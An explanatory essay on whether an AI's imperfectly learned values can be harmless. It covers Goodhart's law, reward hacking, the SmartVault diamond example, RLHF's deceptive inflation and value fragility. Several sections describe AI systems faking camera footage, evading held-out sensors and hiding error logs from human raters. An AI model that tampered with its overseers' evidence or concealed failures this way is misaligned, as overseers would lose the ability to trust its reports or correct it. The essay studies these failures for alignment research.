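# Whether an AI's learned values can be close enough to human values to be harmless, and the example of the diamond and the faked camera

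## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. It is difficult partly because nobody can write down everything that people want, so developers let a system learn from examples and from human judgements of its behaviour. The values it learns this way will differ somewhat from human values. Some researchers expect that a very capable AI with almost the right values would still bring about a worthless future, while others think such values could be good enough.

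In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of objections to the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival, Katja Grace asks how close an AI's values would have to be to human values to be harmless. She says nobody knows. The question is hard partly because "close" and "harmless" each have several meanings, and an AI's values can be close to human values in one sense and far from them in another.

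### Goals and their stand-ins

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Someone who scores flats on rent, light and the walk to work, then adds up the scores for each flat, is using a small utility function. U stands for the true objective, which is the scores people would give to outcomes if they knew all the relevant facts. Grace defines an agent as maximising utility if it always does whatever scores highest given its beliefs about the world.

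Nobody has a specification of U. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a complete utility function is impossible to specify, because realistic decisions depend on a vast number of interacting variables and no physically possible computer could work through them all. Simple wishes tend to leave something out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold by touching them.

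In practice, designers use a *proxy*, written U′, which is a measurable or learned stand-in for the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from traffic control. A designer who wants shorter journeys might tell a few self-driving cars to raise the average speed of all vehicles on the road. This is sensible because, with ordinary human drivers, higher speeds are correlated with shorter journeys.

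No instrument directly measures how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers train the proxy as well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the usual method. People compare two samples of behaviour and choose one. Developers train a neural network on many such choices until it can predict which of two samples a person would pick. They then use its predictions to derive a score for any sample, and the result is called a *reward model*. It is like an apprentice judge at a baking contest who has watched the head judge choose between hundreds of pairs of cakes and can now mark a new cake alone.

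*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains an AI using those scores. The AI produces some behaviour, the reward model or a human rater scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the AI to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the contest, this is the baker changing the recipe after every mark from the apprentice. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes the human rankings behind RLHF as a partial encoding of human values. The baker is aiming at the apprentice's marks, which only predict the head judge's opinion, and an apprentice who has seen only real cakes might give high marks to a plaster one with perfect icing.

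*Regret* measures what such a mistake costs. If x\* is the option with the highest true value and x′ is the option that the proxy ranks best, then

regret = U(x\*) − U(x′).

Suppose a diner picks a restaurant by its online rating and has an evening worth 6 out of 10, when the best restaurant, next door, would have given them a 9. The regret is the difference, 3. Errors in the ratings of the other restaurants the diner passed over don't change it.

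### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people, or machines, pursue it hard. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the effect in monetary policy. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that statistical regularities there tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it more generally, saying that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, exam results are a fair guide to what pupils have learned until a school's funding depends on them. Teachers then drill pupils on past papers, and results improve without pupils learning any more than before.

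The law has exceptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target does not guarantee that the same option scores highest on both, but also that some proxies never become harmful and that pursuing a proxy harder sometimes does the target no damage. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result showing that the effect depends on how often the proxy is wrong by an extreme amount, compared with how often the true goal takes extreme values. Where huge errors are rare, a very high proxy score usually reflects a good outcome. As they become more common, more of the top scores come from errors, until selecting harder gains nothing. If they are more common still, selecting harder makes the true result worse.

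Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI scores well by a route that its designers did not intend and would reject. The opportunity for it arises easily. In an example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a robot chooses which rooms to clean, and the proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two sets of rooms in opposite orders. The definition sets no minimum for how much the owner must lose, so a proxy can count as hackable even if the only loss is that one bedroom stays dusty.

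### What "close" could mean

Cross and colleagues give a small example that makes the ambiguity easy to see. Two trains are approaching a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight. Turning slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash. The first two columns of numbers below come from the paper, and the last is an invented proxy for comparison.

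| Setting of the switches | Human value | Proxy wrong in one case | Proxy slightly wrong in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

The proxy in the third column matches human values exactly in three cases out of four, but an AI that maximises it will crash the trains, with a regret of 0.9. The proxy in the last column is wrong in every case, but by at most 0.15, and an AI that maximises it will send train 2 on a needless detour, with a regret of 0.2. Which proxy is closer to human values depends on whether we count exact matches, which favours the first, or compare the largest errors, which favours the second.

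One could instead ask for values that are close *on average*. In the table, this standard happens to favour the safer proxy, whose average error is 0.15 against 0.25 for the other. The standard can fail on a larger railway, because each added switch doubles the number of possible settings. Ten switches have 1,024 settings. A proxy that scores 1,023 of them correctly but gives a perfect score to one disastrous setting has an average error of less than 0.001, and an AI that maximises it will still choose the disaster. A proxy that is nearly right in most situations and badly wrong in a few has a *concentrated error*.

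Closeness in every case rules that out. It requires a *uniformly small error*, meaning the proxy is off by at most a small amount in every situation, including ones that have never come up. Some earlier work assumed this, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

The remaining option is to require that the values be close *in the cases that matter*, but those cases are hard to identify because they depend partly on what the AI does. Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to correlate with the true reward only over the situations that arise under a "base policy", a familiar way of behaving such as normal human driving. In situations that the base policy never reaches, the two may differ without limit. This matches how people choose proxies in real life, but it is dangerous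 because a capable AI may seek out those unfamiliar situations if the proxy scores them highly. Testing has the same limitation. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a good result on a test set guarantees accuracy only for data like that in the test, and that optimising a learned reward necessarily changes the data.

Even the size of an error is hard to define. Multiplying every score in a utility function by 100 changes the numbers greatly but leads to all the same choices. Shrinking every score nearly to zero makes the function almost equal to its own negative, even though the two rank every pair of options in opposite orders. To compare two reward functions, Skalse and colleagues convert each to a standard form that removes differences with no effect on choices, rescale it, and then measure the distance between the results. They prove that this distance bounds the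 worst possible regret from above and below, so in their setting a small distance guarantees a small loss. This is the best available answer to what "close" should mean, but using it on a real AI would require the true reward function for comparison, which nobody has.

Grace remarks in a note that values differ along many dimensions, and that any error along some of them could be catastrophic, while others allow some error.

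### What "harmless" could mean

In the weakest sense, an AI is harmless if it causes no catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with an agent that knows nothing. A robot running on an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but does no great damage. For an AI that manages an electricity grid's software, the corresponding baseline is the grid as people run it today without the AI's help. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between this baseline and the much lower value that results when a very capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to anyone's wishes. By this standard, most known mismatches have been harmless. Marklund and colleagues observe that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research were benign.

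Cross and colleagues use "catastrophic" differently. In the extreme case, they call an agent's values catastrophic if pursuing them with ever more power drives human value down to the level of the worst available outcome. At the railway junction, that outcome is a crash. But if every available outcome were tolerable, the values of an agent that settled on the least good one would still count as catastrophic, so a theorem about "catastrophic" values need not be about disasters in the ordinary sense.

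Grace applies a second standard, which is that the future be no worse than people should expect without AI. Without AI, other people would run the future, with values somewhat unlike one's own. She acknowledges that a future can meet this standard and still fall far short of the one a given person would have chosen.

The most demanding standard, low regret, requires that little value be lost compared with the best possible future. An AI can meet the other two standards and still fail this one. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 points, a future run by other people is worth 60, and the threshold for catastrophe is 10. An AI that brings about a future worth 65 avoids catastrophe and does slightly better than other people would have, but its regret is 35.

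People in this debate often answer different versions of the question. When Grace calls some divergence "broadly fine", she means fine compared with rule by other people. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Cross and colleagues credit with the idea that human value is "fragile", claimed in 2009 that a slightly altered version of human values could lead to a world with hardly any value in it. If true, that would settle the question under all three standards. Much of the formal work bounds regret, but such a bound doesn't establish whether the loss would be merely disappointing or disastrous.

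### The exchange of 2022

The debate took its present form within a few days in October 2022. Grace's list, dated 31 August, came out on 14 October on the website of AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, and was described as "Sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument for AI risk." That argument holds that superhuman AI systems will have goals, that those goals will be bad, and that the systems will be able to take control of the future. Several of her objections to the second step concern small differences in values. On 19 October Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied with *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and comment on each other's work. To address small differences, they used a report from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. The report, *Eliciting latent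 knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), considers an AI that could tamper with the cameras through which people watch the results of its actions.

In the report's central example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people judge its work by what a camera shows. The AI can score well by keeping the diamond safe or by faking the camera's picture after the diamond is gone.

There are now four competing positions on whether an AI's values can be close enough to human values to be harmless. Yudkowsky and others hold that small errors in an AI's values ruin the outcome once the AI pursues those values hard enough. Grace doubts this and thinks that close may well be good enough. Jenner and Treutlein think that where the errors lie matters more than the total amount of error. A fourth group would rather not depend on getting the values exactly right, and proposes to limit how hard an AI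 pursues its goal and to keep people able to correct it.

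## The diamond, the camera and the faked picture

Christiano and colleagues call the diamond's vault the SmartVault. It is full of sensors, traps and other machinery that could stop even a very sophisticated robbery if operated in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to run the machinery, so they build an AI to do it.

### How the vault's AI chooses a plan

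The core of the AI is a *predictor*, a model that has learned to forecast camera footage. Given what the camera shows now and a sequence of actions the AI might carry out, it outputs what the camera would show afterwards. If the action is to slam a steel door as a thief walks in, the predictor might output a picture of a closed door and the diamond on its pedestal.

People look at forecasts like this one and give a good mark if the picture shows a diamond on the pedestal and a bad mark if it shows an empty pedestal. The developers then train a reward model on these marks. A search runs many sequences of actions through the predictor, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast picture gets the best mark from the reward model.

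This lets people benefit from plans they can't understand. They don't have to know why dimming the lights and opening a certain valve defeats a burglar, as long as the final picture shows the diamond. A shopkeeper who can't read computer code judges a web designer in much the same way, by whether the website works.

### How a faked picture wins

Some of the plans that people can't follow produce a good picture without keeping the diamond safe. One plan might swap the diamond for a glass replica, and another might feed the camera an old recording. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. In each case the camera shows a diamond, and even close study of the picture wouldn't reveal the trick, so people give the plan the same mark as one that keeps the real diamond safe.

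A plan that fakes the picture can score higher than an honest one. Suppose the best honest plan saves the diamond in 90 robberies out of 100, while playing a recording makes the picture look right in 99. The search will choose the recording. If the diamond survives only 20 robberies out of 100 under that plan, and a saved diamond counts as 1, the regret is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Improving the search doesn't help, because a search that covers more plans will also find more ways to fake the picture.

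The AI can do this without malice, because the diamond's location affects a plan's mark only by affecting the picture. Alexander warns against thinking that the thief has outwitted the AI. Even an AI that could easily stop him would let him tape up his photograph if that led to a higher mark.

Christiano and colleagues reason that the predictor must also somehow represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. If it treated the camera as working normally, it would forecast an empty pedestal after a theft, when the screen will show a diamond. The system therefore contains information that would change people's judgement but is missing from the picture. This argument is strongest for the tampering itself, because once a recording is playing, the predictor can forecast the picture without working out where the thief took the diamond. Christiano and colleagues hope to get at the information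 by training the model to answer questions, but it might learn to give the answers that a person watching the screen would believe.

### Earlier versions of the problem

Researchers had described similar failures before. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered an AI that can change its own inputs at will, an ability they called the "delusion box". An entry on the website LessWrong, *delusion box*, explains why a reinforcement-learning agent would use it. Such an agent values only what its inputs show, so it would choose whichever inputs signal the most reward, regardless of what happened outside. The SmartVault's AI differs in that it fakes what other people see. Its own forecasts stay accurate, so it remains good at planning.

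*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas, including, as *Stable Pointers to Value II* notes, the problem of "generalizable environmental goals". An environmental goal concerns the state of the world rather than what the AI's senses report about it. In an example from the AI Alignment Forum's entry *environmental goals*, people want an AI to put one apricot on a plate, but training shapes its behaviour around the inputs it receives, which are a video feed of the room and a signal from an observer who presses a button.

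### Would more cameras help?

The owner could install more cameras and point them at each other, so that if someone taped a photograph over one lens, another camera would show it. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are sensible, but give two reasons not to rely on them.

One reason is that the defence may fail against an AI that can carry out sufficiently sophisticated plans. Even if ten cameras were enough for last year's AI, they may not be enough for next year's. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case. Their other reason is that the owner would be in a dangerous and unstable position, adding sensor after sensor to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it. The AI would keep searching for plans that fool the owner and would withhold what it knew about those plans.

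People could also refuse to build AI systems that choose plans too complicated for humans to follow. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the risk, but they worry that such systems may be so effective that someone would deploy them anyway.

A cleverer use of extra sensors is to leave some of them out of the scoring. Suppose the owner judges plans only by the main camera and keeps a second camera in the ceiling as a check. Faking the ceiling camera's picture would not improve a plan's score. If it took any effort that could go into making the main camera's fake picture more convincing, the search would favour plans that left the ceiling camera alone. The main camera would then show a diamond while the ceiling camera showed an empty pedestal, and the owner would know something was wrong without understanding how the AI faked the picture.

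This *held-out* sensor makes faking harder to hide, but a plan can still fool it by accident, because a glass replica also looks like a diamond from the ceiling. A different kind of instrument, such as a scale under the pedestal, would be a better check, since a replica that looks right may still have the wrong weight.

The check also becomes less reliable with use. Suppose the owner retrains the AI whenever the two cameras disagree and stops once they agree. By then the AI may have learned to guard the diamond, or it may have hit on a plan that fools both cameras. The ceiling camera has helped determine which version of the AI the owner keeps, so it is no longer an independent check on that AI.

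In a later post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano described how held-out sensors and similar proposals could fail. A capable AI might notice the extra sensors, or guess where they are from what it knows about the owner's past actions. Some tampering might escape every possible sensor. He imagined an AI that secretly builds many tiny machines, which take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies. If someone broke an egg to test whether it was real, the machines could make the cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk.

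The owner might instead ask another AI to design an experiment that would expose any tampering, perhaps by giving instructions for building an X-ray machine to look into the room. Christiano worries that the "experiment" could itself tamper with the sensors. It would then produce alarming results even if nothing had been wrong in the room, so the owner would learn nothing from them. The owner could prevent this by allowing only experiments simple enough for people to understand, but then a human experimenter would have to detect tampering by a far more capable AI.

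Christiano claims only that these failures are possible and does not estimate how likely they are. In a comment on the post, a reader replied that people control the AI's training data, so an AI trained only on data from before a new sensor was installed is unlikely to plan for that sensor. This seems right, but an AI that knows a lot about people might still expect a diamond's owner to hide a camera somewhere.

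The two sides are mostly planning for different AIs. Someone who wants a guarantee against any AI, however capable, has reason to worry about the machines that fake an egg. But those machines are a poor reason to leave out the scale under the pedestal when the AI is much less capable.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

The same failure can occur without a camera. People judge an AI by evidence such as logs, test results or the AI's own account of its work, and that evidence can look good when the work is bad. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users who rate an answer without seeing the web pages the chatbot consulted. It also describes a hypothetical AI that manages someone's savings and tells the owner the savings are growing when they are shrinking. People could often see more if they had time, but checking everything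 takes longer as tasks become more complicated.

Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF does in these conditions. Earlier theory assumed that the rater comparing two samples of behaviour sees everything that happened. On that assumption, and with a standard model of noisy human choice, enough comparisons reveal which behaviour people would prefer. Lang and colleagues instead assume that the rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges each sample by its average value across the possibilities. This average is the sample's *apparent value*.

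They prove that ordinary RLHF then rewards the behaviour with the highest apparent value, if the same events always produce the same evidence. Even unlimited comparisons don't remove the error, because the rater makes the same mistake every time the same misleading evidence comes up.

In the simplest example, an AI assistant installs the drivers for a graphics chip and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the chip. The rater sees only a log. If the assistant adds an instruction that discards error messages, a failed CUDA installation leaves no trace, and the log looks exactly as it would if the assistant had installed the drivers and stopped.

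Installing both the drivers and CUDA is worth 11 points, and installing only the drivers is worth 1. If the assistant tries to install CUDA and fails, the result is worth −4 if the log shows the error and −5 if the assistant hides it, because the rater dislikes concealment. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and a rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after installing the drivers or hid a failure. The rater scores that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, so a hidden failure looks better than a failure shown in the log, which scores −4.

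The table gives the average result for each behavior, using the formulas of Lang and colleagues. The first pair of columns covers the case just described. In the second pair, the installation succeeds only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failure.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True value, even chance | Apparent value, even chance | True value, long odds | Apparent value, long odds |
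|---|---|---|---|---|
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

If CUDA has an even chance of success, the best behaviour is to try it and log any error. But hiding errors has the highest apparent value, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The AI makes its work look better by causing the rater to overestimate it more than they would under the best behaviour, here by 1.5 points instead of 0.

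A moderately suspicious rater doesn't prevent this. In the example, the assistant learns to hide errors unless the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Concealment may not even require action. In another example from the paper, a log stays silent when a package installs successfully. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means success, the assistant learns not to attempt the installation, and the rater overestimates its work by 4.5 points.

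RLHF goes wrong in a different way when CUDA will probably fail to install. The assistant should then stop after installing the drivers, but the suspicious rater would take the silent log as a sign of concealment, so stopping has the lowest apparent value of any option. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt the installation and log the likely failure, which lowers the true value by 3.5 points and only shows that it has nothing to hide. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. The AI gets the rater to underestimate its work less, but it does worse work than it could have. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

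Scott Emmons, who worked on the paper with Lang, explained both faults to Filan (2024) in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. He imagined himself as a child who wants to play outside but whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch would be deceptive inflation. Overjustification would be carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working, even though the detour takes longer and they are trying to watch television.

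The main theorem of Lang and colleagues is that RLHF in these conditions must produce at least one of the two faults whenever it leads the AI away from the truly best behaviour. The reason is a short piece of arithmetic. On average,

apparent value − true value = overestimate − underestimate.

Suppose training replaces the truly best behaviour with one that looks better but is worse. The apparent value rises and the true value falls, so the difference between them increases. That difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so either the overestimate has gone up or the underestimate has gone down. Deceptive inflation is a larger overestimate together with a higher apparent value. Overjustification is a smaller underestimate together with a lower true value.

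This definition doesn't refer to what the AI intends. Filan pointed out the odd consequence that whether an AI counts as deceptive can depend on how badly the person reasons. For example, a robot might open a refrigerator door and leave its gullible owner believing that it has cleaned the whole house. Emmons replied that the definition makes most sense for behaviour that training has selected. If opening the refrigerator earns the robot more approval, it will learn to do so by trial and error, even if it has no idea what its owner believes.

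Filan also questioned whether overjustification is always bad. An AI that gives up some performance to keep people well informed may be good for someone who worries about what it is doing or has to design the next version. On this view, the AI in the software example gives up 3.5 points to produce a clear log. Those points count as a loss in the theorem because it measures only how well the AI does the task.

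How much harm deceptive inflation does depends on how bad the hidden failures are. In the software example the regret is only half a point. Suppose instead that a hidden failure is worth 90 points less than an open one, perhaps because a hospital is about to rely on the computer, and that the rater thinks there is only a 5% chance that a silent log conceals a failure. By the same formulas, hiding errors has an apparent value of 3.6, slightly more than the 3.5 for logging them, so RLHF still favours hiding them. The true value of hiding them is −41.5, so the regret is 45, even though the rater judges every other kind of log correctly.

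Lang and colleagues checked their results by running RLHF on these small examples with a simulated rater. When they varied the rater's suspicion and the penalty for hiding errors, the assistant switched between hiding and logging exactly where the formula predicted. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often real raters hold beliefs that would lead them to reward concealment.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning system information about what the rater can see and what the rater believes on seeing it, so that the system could correct for the rater's limited view. In four test cases where ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behaviour, the corrected method produced the right behaviour in three of them, although they put one of those successes down to luck.

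In the failed case, the assistant hides errors at even odds. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant set error messages to be discarded. We therefore can't tell from the rater's choices how much they value each kind of success separately. A learned reward that gives a very high value to success with error messages switched off fits all the ratings perfectly, yet trains the assistant to hide its failures.

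When the ratings leave no such ambiguity, closeness offers some protection. Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in describing the rater's beliefs then causes only a small error in the learned values, and they derive a limit on the regret. To use this result, developers would need to know roughly what a rater believes after seeing each possible piece of evidence. Those beliefs differ from person to person, and in a complicated setting no rater has a belief about everything that might have happened.

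## The view that small errors in values ruin the outcome

Small errors in an AI's values may do far more damage than small errors about a rater's beliefs. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit, reliably and in detail, both human morals and "metamorals", roughly the standards people use to judge and revise their morals.

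Yudkowsky has no objection to a strange future. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, a later reposting on LessWrong, describes a future that goes well as interesting but incomprehensible by today's standards. His essay opens with an imagined critic who would be content with a galactic civilisation of agents nothing like us, as long as they found value and interest in their own goals. Yudkowsky worries that the critic assumes too much, because an AI with other goals might fill the galaxy with things that find no interest in anything.

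### Futures with one thing missing

To support the claim, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have all but one human value. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued people's feelings but not their contact with reality might give them the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend when neither had happened. With a mind that did not value consciousness, real discoveries might continue with no conscious being to enjoy them.

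In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of the most important human qualities. He says that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value, and that if aliens had evolved just these few qualities, we might want to be their friends. This suggests some parts of human values matter much more than others, although he calls making such a list a fool's errand because human nature is complicated.

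Yudkowsky argues that efficient search alone would not give an AI something like human boredom. Any efficient searcher has a reason to try new things, and fruit flies and coastguards search in similar patterns because those patterns work well. But he says most possible utility maximisers would explore only as much as was useful and then spend most of their time repeating the best option they had found, whereas people want variety even when they have nothing left to look for.

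Grace objects that these examples delete whole components of human values, which is more than a small error. In Yudkowsky's defence, an omission can be a small share of what an AI has to learn and still have a large effect. For example, a recipe that leaves out only the step of taking the cake out of the oven will produce a burnt cake.

A future that nobody aimed at human values could still have value. The usual argument that it wouldn't is about resources. A world that is good for people needs matter and energy arranged in particular ways, and almost any other goal would use them differently. For example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could turn gardens into paperclips because it can use the material, even if it doesn't hate gardens.

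### Why pursuing a goal harder can make things worse

Different goals often lead to the same actions at first. A parent who wants healthy children and a parent who wants tall children will both start by feeding them well. If they keep looking for ways to get more of what they want, only the parent who wants tall children will turn to growth hormones.

A proxy can stop matching the true objective once a capable AI searches beyond the familiar options. If the two become completely unrelated, the option that scores highest on the proxy is worth about as much as one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter contain nothing that people care about.

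The argument is weaker if the AI's values and human values still partly agree at the extremes. It also depends on whose values the AI is meant to share, since someone who cares only about preventing suffering might be fairly satisfied with a universe of rocks.

Searching through more options can turn a good proxy into a bad one. Suppose an AI draws options at random and carries out the one that scores highest on its proxy. Most options have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy scores them correctly. But one option in a thousand is a disaster worth 0, and the proxy scores it above everything else.

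| Options the AI considers | Chance that it picks a disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | below 0.001 |

Considering more options helps at first because the AI finds better ordinary ones. Beyond a few dozen, the growing chance of a disaster outweighs that gain. Developers who tested the AI with 30 options would see it do well 97% of the time and might reasonably conclude that a more powerful version would do better.

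This is why people who hold the fragility view give little weight to good behaviour by weaker systems. Their argument depends on the AI searching that hard, which some researchers hope to prevent.

### A theorem about leaving things out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turn the point about omissions into a theorem. They describe the world with a list of attributes that people care about, such as health or leisure, and assume that more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an AI can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

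People give the AI a proxy that counts some of the attributes and omits at least one, and nobody corrects the proxy afterwards. The AI then changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it forever if it has no maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If any were higher, the AI could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes. They note that this needn't be bad, because the minimum may be tolerable.

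The main theorem is that, for any level of true value, however low, the AI will eventually push true value down to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy that omits something, whatever method the AI uses to maximise it.

The proof uses the same trade as the first result. Among all the possible states in which true value is at least the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the AI can still take a little from the omitted attribute and use it to raise one that the proxy counts. The new state has a higher proxy score than any of those states, so its true value must be below the chosen level. An AI that keeps raising the proxy will therefore eventually push true value below that level.

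The theorem also requires, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, this holds, for example, when each attribute adds less value per unit of resources the more of it people have. They also prove that if the condition fails, an AI can raise its score on some incomplete proxy as far as possible without permanently lowering true value.

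A system that recommends online content illustrates the model. Its designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four stand at 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the system keeps shifting resources. If diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, the system stops when both reach zero, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and a total of 14.1.

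The designers end up worse off than when they started, but they keep about 70% of the best possible value despite omitting half of what they care about. The theorem's unlimited losses require attributes that can fall much further. Whether human values contain such attributes is an empirical question.

### Dividing one unit between two things

A smaller example shows the difference between leaving something out and giving it slightly the wrong weight. An AI divides one unit of resources between x and y, and the result is worth x times y. For instance, x could be food and y water, with neither any use without the other. An equal split gives the best possible result, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

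Now suppose the AI maximises x^0.6 × y^0.4, a proxy that also multiplies x and y but gives x more weight. The AI spends 0.6 on x and 0.4 on y, and the result is worth 0.24. If the proxy leaves y out, the AI spends everything on x and the result is worth nothing.

| What the AI maximises | Spent on x | Spent on y | Value if people need both (x × y) | Value if either will do (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
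| x and y multiplied, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| x and y multiplied, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 1 |
| x alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x and y added, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The slightly wrong weights reduce the value by only 4%. In this example the loss is the square of the distance from an equal split, so a distance of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, and a distance of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.0001. The AI would have to put about 85% of the resources into x to lose half the value.

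The proxy in the last row of the table is more worrying. It includes both x and y, with the same weights as the second row, but adds them instead of multiplying them. A unit spent on x then always scores more than a unit spent on y, so the AI buys no y. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would have the same effect. An AI's learned values can therefore include everything people care about, with roughly the right weights, and still lead to a worthless result because they combine those things in the wrong way.

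None of these mistakes matters if x and y can replace each other. If x is tea and y is coffee, and people like them equally, every split is worth 1. The condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem fails here too, because the AI can keep replacing y with x that is just as good. So the case for fragility is strongest for things whose loss nothing else can make up for. Yudkowsky's examples are of this kind, since no number of discoveries makes up for having nobody there to enjoy them.

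Small errors in weight can also compound. Suppose value is the product of 200 things instead of two, and the AI gives half of them 20% too much and the other half 20% too little. Each pair keeps 96% of its value, as in the second row, but a hundred pairs multiplied together keep only 0.96^100, or less than 2%. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also considers value as a product of factors when discussing whether an ideal future is fragile. If value is instead a sum of many separate goods, an error in one leaves the others intact.

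### Attempts to state fragility formally

Some slight changes to an AI's values are obviously ruinous and others are obviously not. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives an example of each. Putting a minus sign in front of a utility function is a tiny change to its description, but an AI that maximises the result will bring about the worst outcome it can. If values instead have a smooth, bowl-like shape with a single best point, a small change in them moves that point only slightly. The note also presents, as a belief to investigate, the claim that a substantial share of the approximate values an AI might really end up with would lead to catastrophe and another substantial share would lead to a good outcome. It doesn't estimate either share.

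Cross and colleagues went further and asked which tests of an AI's values would rule out catastrophe, which they define as driving human value to the lowest available level. They represent an AI's power by a number k. In one version, the chance of each outcome is proportional to its starting chance multiplied by e^(k × score), so a larger k puts more weight on high-scoring outcomes.

This formula applies to the railway junction from earlier, with the proxy that was wrong only about the crash. If all four settings start out equally likely, the average human value is 0.5 when k is 0. When k is 10, the trains crash 70% of the time and the average falls to 0.26. When k is 100, they almost always crash.

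Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world with a limited number of outcomes, a single error is enough for catastrophe if people regard no outcome as perfect. If people regard some outcomes as perfect and their values distinguish at least three levels, a catastrophe requires the AI to misjudge all the perfect outcomes and at least one other. The number of errors required therefore rises with the number of outcomes people regard as perfect. On a railway with 1,024 settings, 99 of them perfect, the AI would have to misjudge at least 100 to cause a catastrophe.

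Cross and colleagues' result for a continuous world is more worrying. Suppose a test guarantees that the AI's values are within 0.001 of human values except in one case in a million. A catastrophic proxy can still pass. To build one, they start from human values and add a very thin spike at the worst possible outcome, so that the AI scores that outcome as the best. The spike covers so little of the range of outcomes that the test doesn't exclude it. If the test is tightened to one case in a billion, a thinner spike still passes.

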